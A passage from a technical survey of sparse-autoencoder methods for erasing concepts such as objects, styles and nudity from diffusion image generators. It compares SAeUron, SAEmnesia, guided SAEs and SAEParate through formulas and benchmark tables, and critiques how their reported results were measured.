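Pooling works because much of an activation carries over from one timestep to the next. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) predicted activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from those ten steps earlier, using a linear formula that accounted for 67% of their variance. A pooled SAE can also learn features for particular stages without being given the timestep. In SAeUron, features tend to activate either mostly in the early timesteps or mostly in the middle and late ones.

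Yeung and colleagues compared several designs with similar numbers of active features. One treats a patch's activations at six timesteps as a single long vector, so each feature describes a whole course of generation. Their own design first subtracts what the linear formula predicts, leaving the changes that are new at each step. To test the designs, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They then trained a classifier to identify, from the SAE activations, which of four possible points the switch happened at, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

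| Design | Variance of the activations explained | Switch point identified |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE per timestep, trained on the new changes | 44% | 63% |
| One SAE for all timesteps | 53% | 35% |
| One SAE for the whole course of generation | 58% | 31% |
| The same, trained on the new changes | 47% | 45% |

The pooled SAE is poor at showing when something changed. This matters for studying the model but much less for removal, since an eraser runs at a known timestep and can use features chosen for it. SAEs that cover the whole course of generation have a more serious drawback for removal, because their activations depend on all six timesteps and so cannot be computed until the picture is finished.

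Another option is to give a single SAE information about the timestep. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, did this for PixArt, an image generator whose denoiser is a transformer. Before encoding a vector $x$, their SAE rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the timestep:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

The starting values come from PixArt's own layers, which already adjust their activations in this way. Training converged faster, and the average error on new data fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors rose only from 0.935 to 0.944. Huang and colleagues report 40 hours of training on eight A100 graphics cards, and they needed one SAE for each of the model's 28 layers. Their SAEs allow 5% of the features to be active. With 73,728 features, that would be about 3,700 per patch,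 compared with 32 in SAeUron, which makes a close reconstruction easier to achieve.

Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single SAE for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. Earlier work studied the same four blocks in SDXL Turbo, where they appear to have different roles. Lei and Yao rescale each block's updates to a common size, pass them through a small adapter for that block and adjust the encoder for the timestep. The SAE has 10,240 features, of which 20 are active per patch, and its training data came from 10,000 COCO prompts.

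The shared SAE has 28.1 million parameters, while four separate SAEs of the same width have 104.9 million. It left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for the separate SAEs. This second comparison is weak evidence for the benefit of sharing, because the separate SAEs ran on one-step generation without guidance. The adapters clearly help. Without them, the effective rank of the features, which measures the number of independent directions among them, fell from 433 to 187. The timestep adjustment made less difference. When Lei and Yao shifted the range of timesteps used to find a concept's features, the overlap between the features selected before and after the shift was 0.735 with the adjustment and 0.720 without it.

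A shared SAE is attractive for removal because it can suppress a concept in several blocks at once, leaving fewer ways for the prompt to bring it back. Lei and Yao also found that a concept's activity gradually shifts during generation from block down.2.1 towards blocks mid.0 and up.0.1.

The choice of features is less stable. With different random starting noise, the sets of ten selected features had an overlap of 0.525, or about seven features in common. For the separate SAEs, the overlap was 0.737, or between eight and nine features. Lei and Yao therefore average over several starting points. Styles such as cyberpunk and Monet were also hard to erase, and using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened them without removing them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding all the features that a style is spread across. The training data may also have contributed, since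 COCO captions seldom mention painters.

None of these studies shows that information about the timestep improves removal. Yeung and colleagues come closest. They tested how well different designs steer a picture towards another prompt, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent eraser, still trains on one block with all timesteps pooled and the BatchTopK rule, which remains a sensible default for someone starting out.

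### When the training data lack the concept

Cywiński and Deja also tested an SAE on concepts missing from its training data. They trained it on a random 25 of the 50 UnlearnCanvas styles, leaving the other settings unchanged, and then used it to remove styles from both halves.

| Styles to remove | Unlearning accuracy (UA) | Other styles retained (IRA) | Objects retained (CRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
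| Seen in training | 99.76% | 99.23% | 98.48% |
| Not seen in training | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |

The 51% gives some support to Cywiński and Deja's claim that SAEs generalise, since without any removal the classifier would miss only a few per cent of the styles. But about half of the pictures still showed the style meant to be removed, and about a third of the pictures in other styles were no longer recognisable as those styles. A likely explanation is that the SAE had no separate feature for an unseen style, so the method suppressed features that also served other styles. The retention figures call for some caution, because the study gives a CRA of 80.74% for all 50 styles together, which is lower than the figure for either half and so cannot be their average.

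The test was also fairly easy, because the image generator itself had learned all 50 styles and the unseen ones were filters from the same image editor as the rest. Removal might work less well for concepts that differ more from the training data.

Suppose an illustrator asks a company to block a style that was not included in its SAE's training data. The company can generate pictures with and without the style, look for features that differ between the two sets, and test what suppressing them does. If the style persists or other styles get worse, it can add suitable prompts to the training data and train again. Retraining with SAeUron's settings takes one to two and a half days on one graphics card. The new SAE will have different features, so the company must again find the features for every earlier removal. For one urgent request, a closed-form eraser such as UCE is much quicker.

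A broad training set makes it more likely that a useful feature already exists, but the test with 25 styles does not show how broad the set has to be. Even with a very broad SAE, someone still has to name the concept and choose its features before the eraser can block it.

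## Choosing the features of a concept and suppressing them

Each SAE in SAeUron has 20,480 unlabelled features. To remove dogs, Cywiński and Deja use a score computed from example pictures to find the few features that belong to dogs. They then suppress those features with a negative multiplier, whose size they tune separately for each object.

### Scoring the features

Computing the score requires pictures with and without the concept. For objects, Cywiński and Deja used 80 prompts per object, as in training. For styles, they used 20 prompts per style, one about each object (such as a goldfish in a bowl or a man hiking through a forest). They generated the pictures in 100 timesteps and recorded the activation of every feature.

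Let $D_c$ be the activation vectors from pictures with concept $c$, $D_{\neg c}$ those from all other pictures, and $D$ the two together. Let $\mu(i, t, D)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ at timestep $t$ over a set $D$. The score of the feature is then

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_{j}\mu(j,t,D_c)+\delta} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_{j}\mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})+\delta}$$

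where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation. Surkov and colleagues used the same kind of difference to turn a bunny into a pig, but they compared regions of two pictures, while SAeUron averages over many pictures and computes a separate score for every timestep.

Suppose that at one timestep, a "muzzle" feature responds to the snouts of dogs and an "outline" feature responds to the edges of any object. Suppose also that the average activations of all features add up to 50 on dog pictures and 40 on the other pictures.

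| Feature | Mean, dog pictures | Mean, other pictures | Share, dog pictures | Share, other pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Outline | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |

The plain differences between the means are 0.71 for "muzzle" and 0.50 for "outline", which would make "outline" look almost as typical of dogs as "muzzle". Dividing by the totals corrects for the fact that dog pictures activate every feature a little more.

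A score of 0.014 is realistic, even though it looks tiny. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest score of any SAeUron feature for "Flowers" was 0.0166. Most features score close to zero, and the top scores are higher early in generation than later.

Cywiński and Deja first discard dead features and those that activate more often than 99% of the others. They then select the $\tau_c$ features with the highest scores at each timestep, so "two features for dogs" means two per timestep, and the pair may change from one timestep to the next.

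The formula has two weaknesses. It gives higher scores to features with a lot of activation, so a feature that only dogs activate, but weakly, can rank below a stronger and less exclusive one. It also compares dogs with the average of 19 other objects, so a feature that is also active for just one of them loses little of its score. If a feature has a share of 0.015 on both dogs and cats and zero on the other 18 objects, its average share on non-dogs is about 0.0008 and its score is 0.0142, barely below the 0.015 of a feature with the same share on dogs and none on other objects.

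For the first 10 of the 100 timesteps, one feature, number 17704, is selected for both cats and dogs. It is active on the heads of both animals. Cywiński and Deja think this overlap is the main reason that removing one animal damages pictures of the other. In later timesteps, the features selected for one animal are inactive or much weaker on the other.

### Checking what the chosen features respond to

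Cywiński and Deja checked the selection in several ways, including with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding the five recorded examples with the most similar feature activations. They gave it two features per object, 40 in all, and took the activations from the unconditional pass, so any information about the object had to come from the partly formed picture rather than the prompt.

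The 40 selected features identified the object with high accuracy at most timesteps. Forty random features did worse, but still far better than the 5% expected from guessing. This supports the selection but also suggests that information about an object is spread over many other features. For styles, the selected features were about as accurate as the whole SAE.

Heat maps show where in the picture a feature is active. Features selected for the "Bricks" style are active on the brick pattern of the background and mostly inactive on the object, while those selected for butterflies are active on the butterfly in any style. Several of the top features for dogs correspond to parts such as ears or paws. Some features from the early timesteps are harder to interpret. The maps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they don't show how strong an activation is.

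*SAEmnesia* maps the top feature of an ordinary, unsupervised SAE for two other objects, architectures and rabbits. In both cases, the feature covers only part of the object, and the part changes from one timestep to the next. Cassano and colleagues take this as a sign that no single feature captures the whole object.

GPT-4o also described each feature in a sentence, after seeing five pictures and then the same five with the active regions marked. Its descriptions of rabbit features mention the face and ears, those of tree features mention branching structures, and those of waterfall features mention a vertical flow of white water. The pictures seem to have been of the object each feature was selected for, so we cannot tell from the descriptions whether the feature also responds to other things. Labelling SDXL Turbo's features was more demanding because GPT-4o also saw unrelated pictures.

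All these checks concern what activates a feature. To find out what the features do, Cywiński and Deja generated pictures from an empty prompt while adding the directions of a style's top features at every timestep. The pictures visibly took on the style, for instance Picasso or Pastel. This is better evidence for removal than a heat map, but it consists only of example pictures for five styles, with no objects.

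### The suppression step

At each timestep, the SAE encodes every patch, and the method changes the activation $z_i$ of a selected feature if it exceeds a threshold:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} \gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i & \text{if } i \in F_c \text{ and } z_i > \mu(i,t,D) \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$F_c$ is the set of selected features and $\gamma_c$ is the negative multiplier. The threshold is the feature's average activation over all the example pictures, with and without the concept. It is meant to leave weakly active features unchanged.

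The threshold is very low for a feature that responds only to the concept. If 20 objects are equally common and a feature's mean activation is 1.5 on dog pictures and 0 on the others, its overall mean is 0.075, so almost any activation passes. The condition excludes more activations for features that are often weakly active on other objects.

The decoder then turns the changed activations back into a vector, and the method adds the reconstruction error of the original vector, $x - \hat x$. Everything the method did not touch cancels out, which leaves

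$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F_c} (z_i' - z_i)\, f_i$$

A patch in which no selected feature passes the threshold therefore goes on to the next block exactly as it was.

The published descriptions differ on the error term. Cywiński and Deja write that the method preserves it, but their pseudocode defines it as a difference between two lists of feature activations. That difference has 20,480 entries and cannot be added to a vector of 1,280, so they must mean $x - \hat x$. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) restates the method without an error term.

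Cywiński and Deja call the multiplier "normalized" by the mean $\mu(i,t,D_c)$, but the formula multiplies by the mean. The activation is therefore multiplied by $\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)$, which is larger for features with a larger mean.

Consider one patch on a dog's head, with illustrative numbers:

- The selected feature has an activation of 2.0, and its mean on dog pictures is 1.5.
- Its mean over all pictures is 0.1, so the activation passes the threshold.
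- With $\gamma_c = -20$, the factor is $-20 \times 1.5 = -30$, and the new activation is $-30 \times 2.0 = -60$.

The activation falls by 62. SAeUron keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so the patch's vector also moves by 62 in the direction opposite to the feature, whereas deleting the feature would have moved it by 2.

In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues measured vectors at this point in the model and found lengths of around 100. If the dog feature accounts for everything the vector has in that direction, suppressing it raises the vector's length from 100 to about 117. With 20 such features at right angles to one another, the total displacement would be $\sqrt{20} \times 62 \approx 277$, nearly three times the original vector's length. Some of the vectors they measured after suppression were about 1,000 long, so moves this large do occur.

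### Ablation, clamping and negative scaling

The choice of suppression method matters most when a feature is inactive or very strongly active. The table shows what the methods described so far do to four activations of the dog feature from the example above. The clamping value of $-60$ is chosen to match SAeUron's result for an activation of 2.

| Method | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
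| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping to −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Clamping to −60 only where the feature is active | 0 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Plain multiplier of −1 | 0 | −0.05 | −2 | −4 |
| SAeUron with $\gamma_c = -20$ | 0 | 0.05 | −60 | −120 |

Clamping without a condition changes every patch of every picture, including pictures unrelated to dogs. Negative scaling leaves an inactive feature at zero, so it edits only the patches where the SAE detects the concept. The edit is largest where the feature was most active.

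Cywiński and Deja describe their method as ablating the features, but a factor of $-30$ goes far beyond strict ablation. This factor corresponds to $\beta = -31$ in Surkov and colleagues' notation, roughly twice the strongest suppression in their SDXL Turbo examples. The comparison is loose because the models and SAEs differ.

Research on language models had already shown that ablation may be too weak. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two of Google's small Gemma models. One feature responds to text about evolution and natural selection. They clamped it wherever it was active while the model answered a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

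With the feature set to 0, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%, and clamping the feature to $-5$ changed very little. Between $-10$ and $-15$, the probability began to shift towards a wrong answer, which reached 99% at about $-18$ to $-20$. The feature's natural activation on the biology questions never exceeded 10.88, so reaching 99% took a negative clamp nearly twice that size.

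Farrell and colleagues also compared clamping with multiplication by a negative constant. Both removed about the same amount of knowledge, but clamping had fewer side effects, especially with several features at once. A plausible reason is that scaling turns an unusually strong activation into an extreme negative one, as the last column of the table shows. It is an open question whether clamping would also have fewer side effects in an image generator, but switching SAeUron to clamping would be a simple change.

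### How the multiplier and the number of features affect removal

Cywiński and Deja varied both settings for three objects: cats, dogs and towers. They tried seven multipliers from 0 to $-30$ and eight numbers of features from 1 to 30. These are some of the resulting values of unlearning accuracy (UA), in per cent, averaged over the three objects:

| Features suppressed | 0 | −5 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
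|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

Ablation, shown in the column for 0, hardly works. UA stays between 1.3% and 8.7% however many features the method deletes, and some of that is probably ordinary classifier error. Negative multipliers raise UA to as much as 97.0%, with 30 features and a multiplier of $-20$.

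Suppressing more features helps more than suppressing a single one more strongly. At a multiplier of $-5$, going from one feature to five raises UA from 5.7% to 68.3%. With one feature, UA never exceeds 63.3%, even at $-25$. One would expect this if the objects are split over several features.

Stronger suppression sometimes lowers UA. With 30 features, UA is 94.7% at $-10$, falls to 80.0% at $-15$, rises to 97.0% at $-20$ and falls again to 80.7% at $-25$. Each figure is an average over three objects, so a single object that goes from fully removed to recognised in half of its pictures would be enough to cause such a drop. The classifier has to give every picture some label, so a badly distorted picture may get the removed object's label by chance.

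Retention changes more smoothly than removal. With the multiplier at 0, the classifiers recognise about 99% of the other objects (IRA) and of the styles (CRA). At the setting with the highest UA, the figures are 93.2% and 93.4%. Because IRA averages over 19 objects, losing one of them completely would lower it by only 5.3 percentage points, so the drop could reflect a large loss on a single object. Cywiński and Deja conclude that the method is robust to both settings except at the extremes, which the grid supports better for retention than for removal.

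The grid is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting final results. For example, one feature at $-15$ gives an average UA of 22.0% in the grid, but Cywiński and Deja used the same setting for cats in the main evaluation and reached 99.4%. If cats had scored that high in the grid, the average of the three objects would have been at least 33%, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

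### Why deletion leaves the concept in the picture

The grid does not show why ablation fails. Other results suggest several likely causes, but their relative importance is unknown.

Feature splitting is probably one reason removal is incomplete, since deleting the features for a dog's ears leaves those for its legs and tail. The nearest-neighbour test is consistent with this, because even randomly chosen features contained information about the object. Selecting features by score may also miss some that are individually weak but together produce a recognisable dog.

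The retained error may also contribute, since it can hold traces of the dog. Ablating the features with and without the error term could test this, although leaving it out would also degrade the rest of the picture.

The rest of the denoiser can also keep the concept in the image. Objects stay visible even without the entire block up.1.1, so deleting a few features there is unlikely to work much better. Other blocks receive the prompt too, and the U-Net's skip connections carry activations from its first half directly to its second, past the edited block. Generation takes many timesteps, and each starts from the latent left by the one before. If a trace of the dog survives one step, the denoiser can build on it in the next.

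A large negative activation can overcome all of this because it can push in the opposite direction harder than the other features and later blocks push back. SAeUron may need such a large push partly because it edits both guidance passes, the arrangement that left the tiger texture invisible in SDXL. Its edits differ between the passes because they depend on the activations in each, but some of their effect may be lost in the same way.

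Suppressing a feature might work only because any large change to the model's activations, whatever its direction, disrupts the computation. Farrell and colleagues tested this in two language models by clamping a randomly chosen feature to a large negative value whenever a selected feature became active. In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more general harm than clamping the selected features, so the direction mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked about as well as the selected ones.

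The same control would be valuable for image generators, where strong suppression visibly damages many images. Cywiński and Deja's steering test shows that the directions selected for styles represent those styles. When objects are suppressed with a multiplier of $-20$ or $-30$, a high UA could come partly from targeted removal and partly from damage to the image.

### Settings for styles and objects

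Styles need almost no tuning. One feature per timestep and a multiplier of $-1$ worked for all 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned both settings separately on validation data. They ended up with between 1 and 30 features and multipliers between $-5$ and $-30$, on average about 15 features and $-21.5$. With these settings SAeUron had the best overall average in their benchmark comparison, but the results for individual objects vary enormously:

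| Object | Features | Multiplier | Pictures in which the classifier still recognises the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 5 | −5 | 0.0% |
| Dogs | 2 | −20 | 0.0% |
| Rabbits | 4 | −30 | 0.2% |
| Cats | 1 | −15 | 0.6% |
| Waterfalls | 30 | −30 | 5.6% |
| Towers | 25 | −20 | 50.0% |
| Butterfly | 3 | −15 | 53.4% |
| Trees | 30 | −25 | 67.2% |
| Statues | 20 | −30 | 73.0% |
| Human | 25 | −20 | 91.4% |

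Suppressing two features is enough to remove dogs, but suppressing 25 has almost no effect on humans, which Cywiński and Deja attribute to the complexity of the class. People vary greatly in pose, clothing and age, so their features may be spread especially widely. Because results differ so much between objects, their average UA of 78.82% describes few of them well.

Styles depend more on a single block than objects do, so their settings should differ somewhat. Part of the difference may also come from the formula, because the mean $\mu(i,t,D_c)$ covers all patches of a picture. Suppose a style feature has an activation of 2 on three quarters of the patches, which gives a mean of 1.5. With $\gamma_c = -1$, the factor applied to its activation is $-1.5$. A feature for dogs' ears might also have an activation of 2, but on only 5% of the patches. Its mean is then 0.1, so it needs $\gamma_c =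 -15$ to reach the same factor. The multipliers for styles and objects thus exaggerate the difference in how strongly the method acts on a patch.

For the same reason, multipliers do not transfer from one SAE to another. If an SAE represents the same vectors with activations twice as large and decoder directions half as long, the same $\gamma_c$ produces a factor twice as strong. Anyone who retrains an SAE therefore has to tune the multipliers again.

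Tuning takes a lot of computation because the only way to judge a setting is to generate images with it and classify them. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano et al.) counts seven multipliers and 30 possible numbers of features, or 210 combinations per object. A full search for the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas would cover 4,200 settings. A coarser grid like the one for cats, dogs and towers needs only 56 combinations per object, but it can miss the best setting when UA jumps by 15 points or more between neighbouring values.

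## Training one feature per concept, and training the suppression into the weights

SAeUron needs so much tuning largely because of feature splitting. It suppresses as many as 205 features to remove nudity. Its training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does nothing to prevent splitting.

People often know which concepts they want to remove, such as dogs, before they train the SAE. Cassano and colleagues therefore built SAEmnesia, which uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature. Guided SAEs and SAEParate use labels in other ways. PEAK trains its SAE without labels, then uses the SAE to fine-tune the image generator.

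### SAEmnesia: one assigned feature per concept

Cassano and colleagues start from an ordinary SAE the same size as SAeUron's. For each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas, they compute SAeUron's score for the features and assign the concept to the highest-scoring one. They then continue training with labels taken from the prompts. If a prompt asks for a dog in Cartoon style, every patch of the picture, including the background, counts as an example of both concepts.

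Let $v_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ before the TopK cut, $i_c$ the feature assigned to concept $c$, and $T$ the set of concepts in the prompt. The concept assignment loss for one vector is

$$L_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c}), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

On a dog picture, the dog feature's loss is 0.69 if its activation is 0 and 0.05 if it is 3, so training pushes the activation up. But this term does not lower the dog feature on pictures of cats, and it does not stop other features from responding to dogs. The full loss therefore has two more terms:

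$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,L_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss plus the auxiliary loss for dead features. The penalty on $\lVert v \rVert_1$ discourages redundant activations. The decorrelation term $L_{\text{DC}}$ is the average correlation between features assigned to objects and features assigned to styles. It does not separate one object from another, and in the final model cats and dogs still share their top feature at 10 timesteps, the same number as in SAeUron.

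Cassano and colleagues set $\beta = 3$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ after comparing 27 combinations. With $\beta = 10$, the generator produced completely white images. They also trained several variants, with these results for objects, in per cent:

| Training | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and style labels, with decorrelation | 91.75 | 93.16 | 88.60 |
| Object and style labels, no decorrelation | 90.90 | 92.11 | 86.46 |
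| Object labels only | 95.75 | 85.92 | 75.09 |
| Object and style labels, no decorrelation, loss applied after the TopK cut | 66.85 | 96.76 | 92.95 |

The first row is the final model, although its scores differ slightly from those in the main results. Style labels make the largest difference to retention. Without them, removing an object also makes the style unrecognisable in a quarter of the pictures, perhaps because the object's feature absorbs part of the style. Decorrelation adds little, and its effects on UA and IRA are smaller than the variation between random seeds. Applying the loss after the cut weakens removal, probably because the loss can then strengthen an assigned feature only where that feature is already among the 32 largest.

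Training with labels concentrates each concept more strongly in a single feature. The highest score of any feature for "Flowers" rises from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and the average multiplier needed to remove an object shrinks from about $-21$ to $-6.6$. The smaller multiplier doesn't necessarily make the edit gentler, because training also raises the activations it multiplies. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues still measured an artefact rate of 49.8%, compared with 57% for SAeUron. Suppressing one feature was not enough to remove nudity, so they suppressed two.

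### Guided SAEs: reserved features

Guided SAEs (G-SAEs) come from research on language models. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one feature for each labelled concept before training begins, so they do not need a score to find it. A sigmoid keeps every activation $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and the label $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. With $m$ labelled concepts, the loss is

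$$L = \frac{\lVert \hat x - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[y_i \log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\Big]$$

Unlike SAEmnesia's assignment loss, this loss also penalises a feature for being active when its concept is absent. An activation of 0.9 in a "dog" feature would add 0.11 to the loss for a dog and 2.30 for a cat.

Härle and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information. In their main ablation, they trained the same SAE without the label term. The best single feature identified a concept with 86% accuracy on average in the SAE trained with labels and 70% in the one trained without them, which needed 41 features to match that accuracy. For every concept, the most informative feature in the G-SAE was the one reserved for it.

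The other features still carry some of the concept. The best of them detects it with about 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so an eraser that suppresses only the reserved feature would leave this information in place. The labels also improved steering less than they improved detection. The score for writing in Shakespearean style rose from 0.64 to 0.72, and the score for avoiding toxicity rose from 0.95 to 0.98.

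Cassano and colleagues were the first to use G-SAEs for removal in an image generator. On each patch where the reserved feature's activation exceeds its average, they shift the vector against the feature's decoder direction by a fixed amount, whereas SAEmnesia's edit grows with the activation. On UnlearnCanvas objects, G-SAE retains other concepts better than SAEmnesia but removes the target less reliably, with a UA of 78.14%. G-SAE's artefact rate is 43.1%.

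### SAEParate: separate patterns instead of single features

SAEParate, from May 2026, lets a concept use several features but trains their overall pattern to differ from the patterns of other concepts. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, first combine the patches of a picture into one vector. If $z_{i,p}$ holds the feature activations at patch $p$ of sample $i$ before the TopK cut, they compute

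$$r_i = \sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,z_{i,p}, \qquad u_i = \frac{r_i}{\lVert r_i \rVert}$$

The weights $\alpha_{i,p}$ come from the generator's cross-attention and add up to one. For a dog picture, they are largest for the patches that attend most to the word "dog". Background patches therefore get little weight, whereas SAEmnesia labels them as dog too.

A contrastive loss then compares each sample with the others in the batch:

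$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

$N$ is the number of samples, and $P(i)$ contains the other samples with the same label as sample $i$. Batches include activations from neighbouring timesteps, so $P(i)$ is never empty. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity noticeably change the loss. In a batch of two dog samples and one cat sample, if a dog sample has a similarity of 0.8 to the other dog and 0.7 to the cat, its loss is 0.21. If its similarity to the cat falls to 0.2, the loss drops to about 0.0002.

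The full loss is $L_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda L_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for objects. Kim and colleagues also give the encoder an extra hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function (GELU), because a single layer may be too simple to separate overlapping concepts. The decoder stays linear, so each feature still has a decoder direction. They choose and suppress features as in SAeUron, but need only one to four features per object.

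They ran the main ablation on an eighth of the training data, so its figures are comparable only with one another:

| Training | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 |
| Extra encoder layer only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 |
| Both | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 |
| Both, with all patches weighted equally | 79.41 | 97.28 | 95.56 |

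The contrastive loss accounts for most of the improvement. The extra layer helps only when combined with it, and the cross-attention weights add 16 points to UA. The separation makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate, raising unexplained variance from 17.2% to 21.7%.

SAEParate has its clearest advantage when the target is a combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, and the generator should still produce dogs in other styles and other objects in Cartoon style. For this test, the contrastive loss puts extra weight on samples that share only the object or only the style. Across 50 such combinations, SAEParate removed the target in 94.11% of pictures and averaged 94.5% over the four removal and retention scores. SAeUron averaged 56.9%, and SAEmnesia, which Kim and colleagues adapted by assigning a feature to each combination, averaged 51.6%.

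### What the reported gains are measured against

Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia improves on SAeUron by 9.22% for objects. The figure is a difference in percentage points between averages of UA, IRA and CRA, and it depends heavily on which SAeUron results one uses:

| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as published | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 90.0 |
| SAeUron, rerun for the SAEmnesia study | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.3 |
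| SAeUron, retrained for the SAEParate study | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.9 |
| SAEParate | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.1 |

The 9.22-point gain is over Cassano and colleagues' own rerun of SAeUron, which used its released code and trained SAEs. Over SAeUron's published results, the gain is only about 1.5 points, with much better removal but worse retention. The retrained SAeUron comes close to the published results, so the low rerun looks like the exception. SAEParate leads both the retrained and published versions by about five points. Longer training does not explain this advantage, since SAeUron did slightly worse when Kim and colleagues trained it for as many epochs as SAEParate.

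SAEmnesia reduces the search by 96.67% because it requires testing only 7 multipliers per object, instead of the 210 combinations in SAeUron's full grid. Compared with the coarser grid of 56 combinations, the reduction would be 87.5%. Neither figure includes training, where SAEmnesia's extra losses raise the measured time from 71 to 385 milliseconds, presumably per step. SAEParate still requires a search over both settings.

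SAeUron already reached a UA of 95.80% for styles, which left little room for improvement. SAEmnesia reaches 96.60% and SAEParate 99.60%. All three retain more than 98% of other styles and of objects.

Removing many objects at once remains difficult. With nine objects removed, SAEmnesia had a UA of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron, but its average of IRA and CRA was only 60.9% (48.4% for SAeUron). In a different test with five objects, this average was 87.7% for SAEParate and 5.0% for SAeUron. However, SAEParate's UA was uneven, at 66.7% for butterflies and 98.0% for architecture.

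Both supervised methods have had preliminary tests on newer generators. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia raised UA from 13.9% to 63.6%, but IRA fell from 85.6% to 45.2%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, whose denoiser is a transformer, SAEParate raised UA from 43.3% to 71.7%, while retention of other objects fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. The classifiers were trained on UnlearnCanvas images, so the absolute values are unreliable, but the trade-off between removal and retention looks worse on these generators than on the benchmark's own model.

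### The price of labels

SAeUron also needs labelled examples, but only after training, to choose the features. SAEmnesia, G-SAE and SAEParate need the labels before training. When the training images are generated, their prompts supply these labels with almost no extra work. It is harder to know in advance which concepts people will want to remove.

Training one feature per concept gives up part of what makes SAEs attractive. *Position* (2025) contrasts SAEs with models whose concepts people specify in advance, and argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. For known concepts in language models, prompting and fine-tuning have steered outputs better than SAEs.

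A concept that comes up after training has no assigned feature, so one has to either retrain the SAE or pick the highest-scoring existing feature, much as in SAeUron. In tests with 25 styles missing from training, SAEmnesia reached a UA of 53.07%, barely above SAeUron's 50.69% in the same study. SAEParate did better, with 72.60% compared with 51.00%, but it used a multiplier ten times as strong as in its main style test. With both methods, about three in ten pictures in other styles lost their style. Learning to separate concepts in general seems to transfer better than assigning features to a fixed list.

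The labels can be fairly coarse. To remove golden retrievers, Kim and colleagues used only two labels, one for golden retrievers and one for 13 other breeds together. SAEParate removed the target in every test picture and retained 77.2% of the other breeds, while SAeUron removed the target in 75.0% of pictures and retained 33.1% of the other breeds. But the target still has to be known before training. For object–style combinations, at least a fifth of each training batch consists of the combinations to be removed, so a different list of targets would require a new SAE.

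Cassano and colleagues assigned 70 concepts to features in SAEmnesia. They expect difficulties with 20,000 or more, because similar concepts already interfere with one another.

### PEAK: using the SAE to fine-tune the generator

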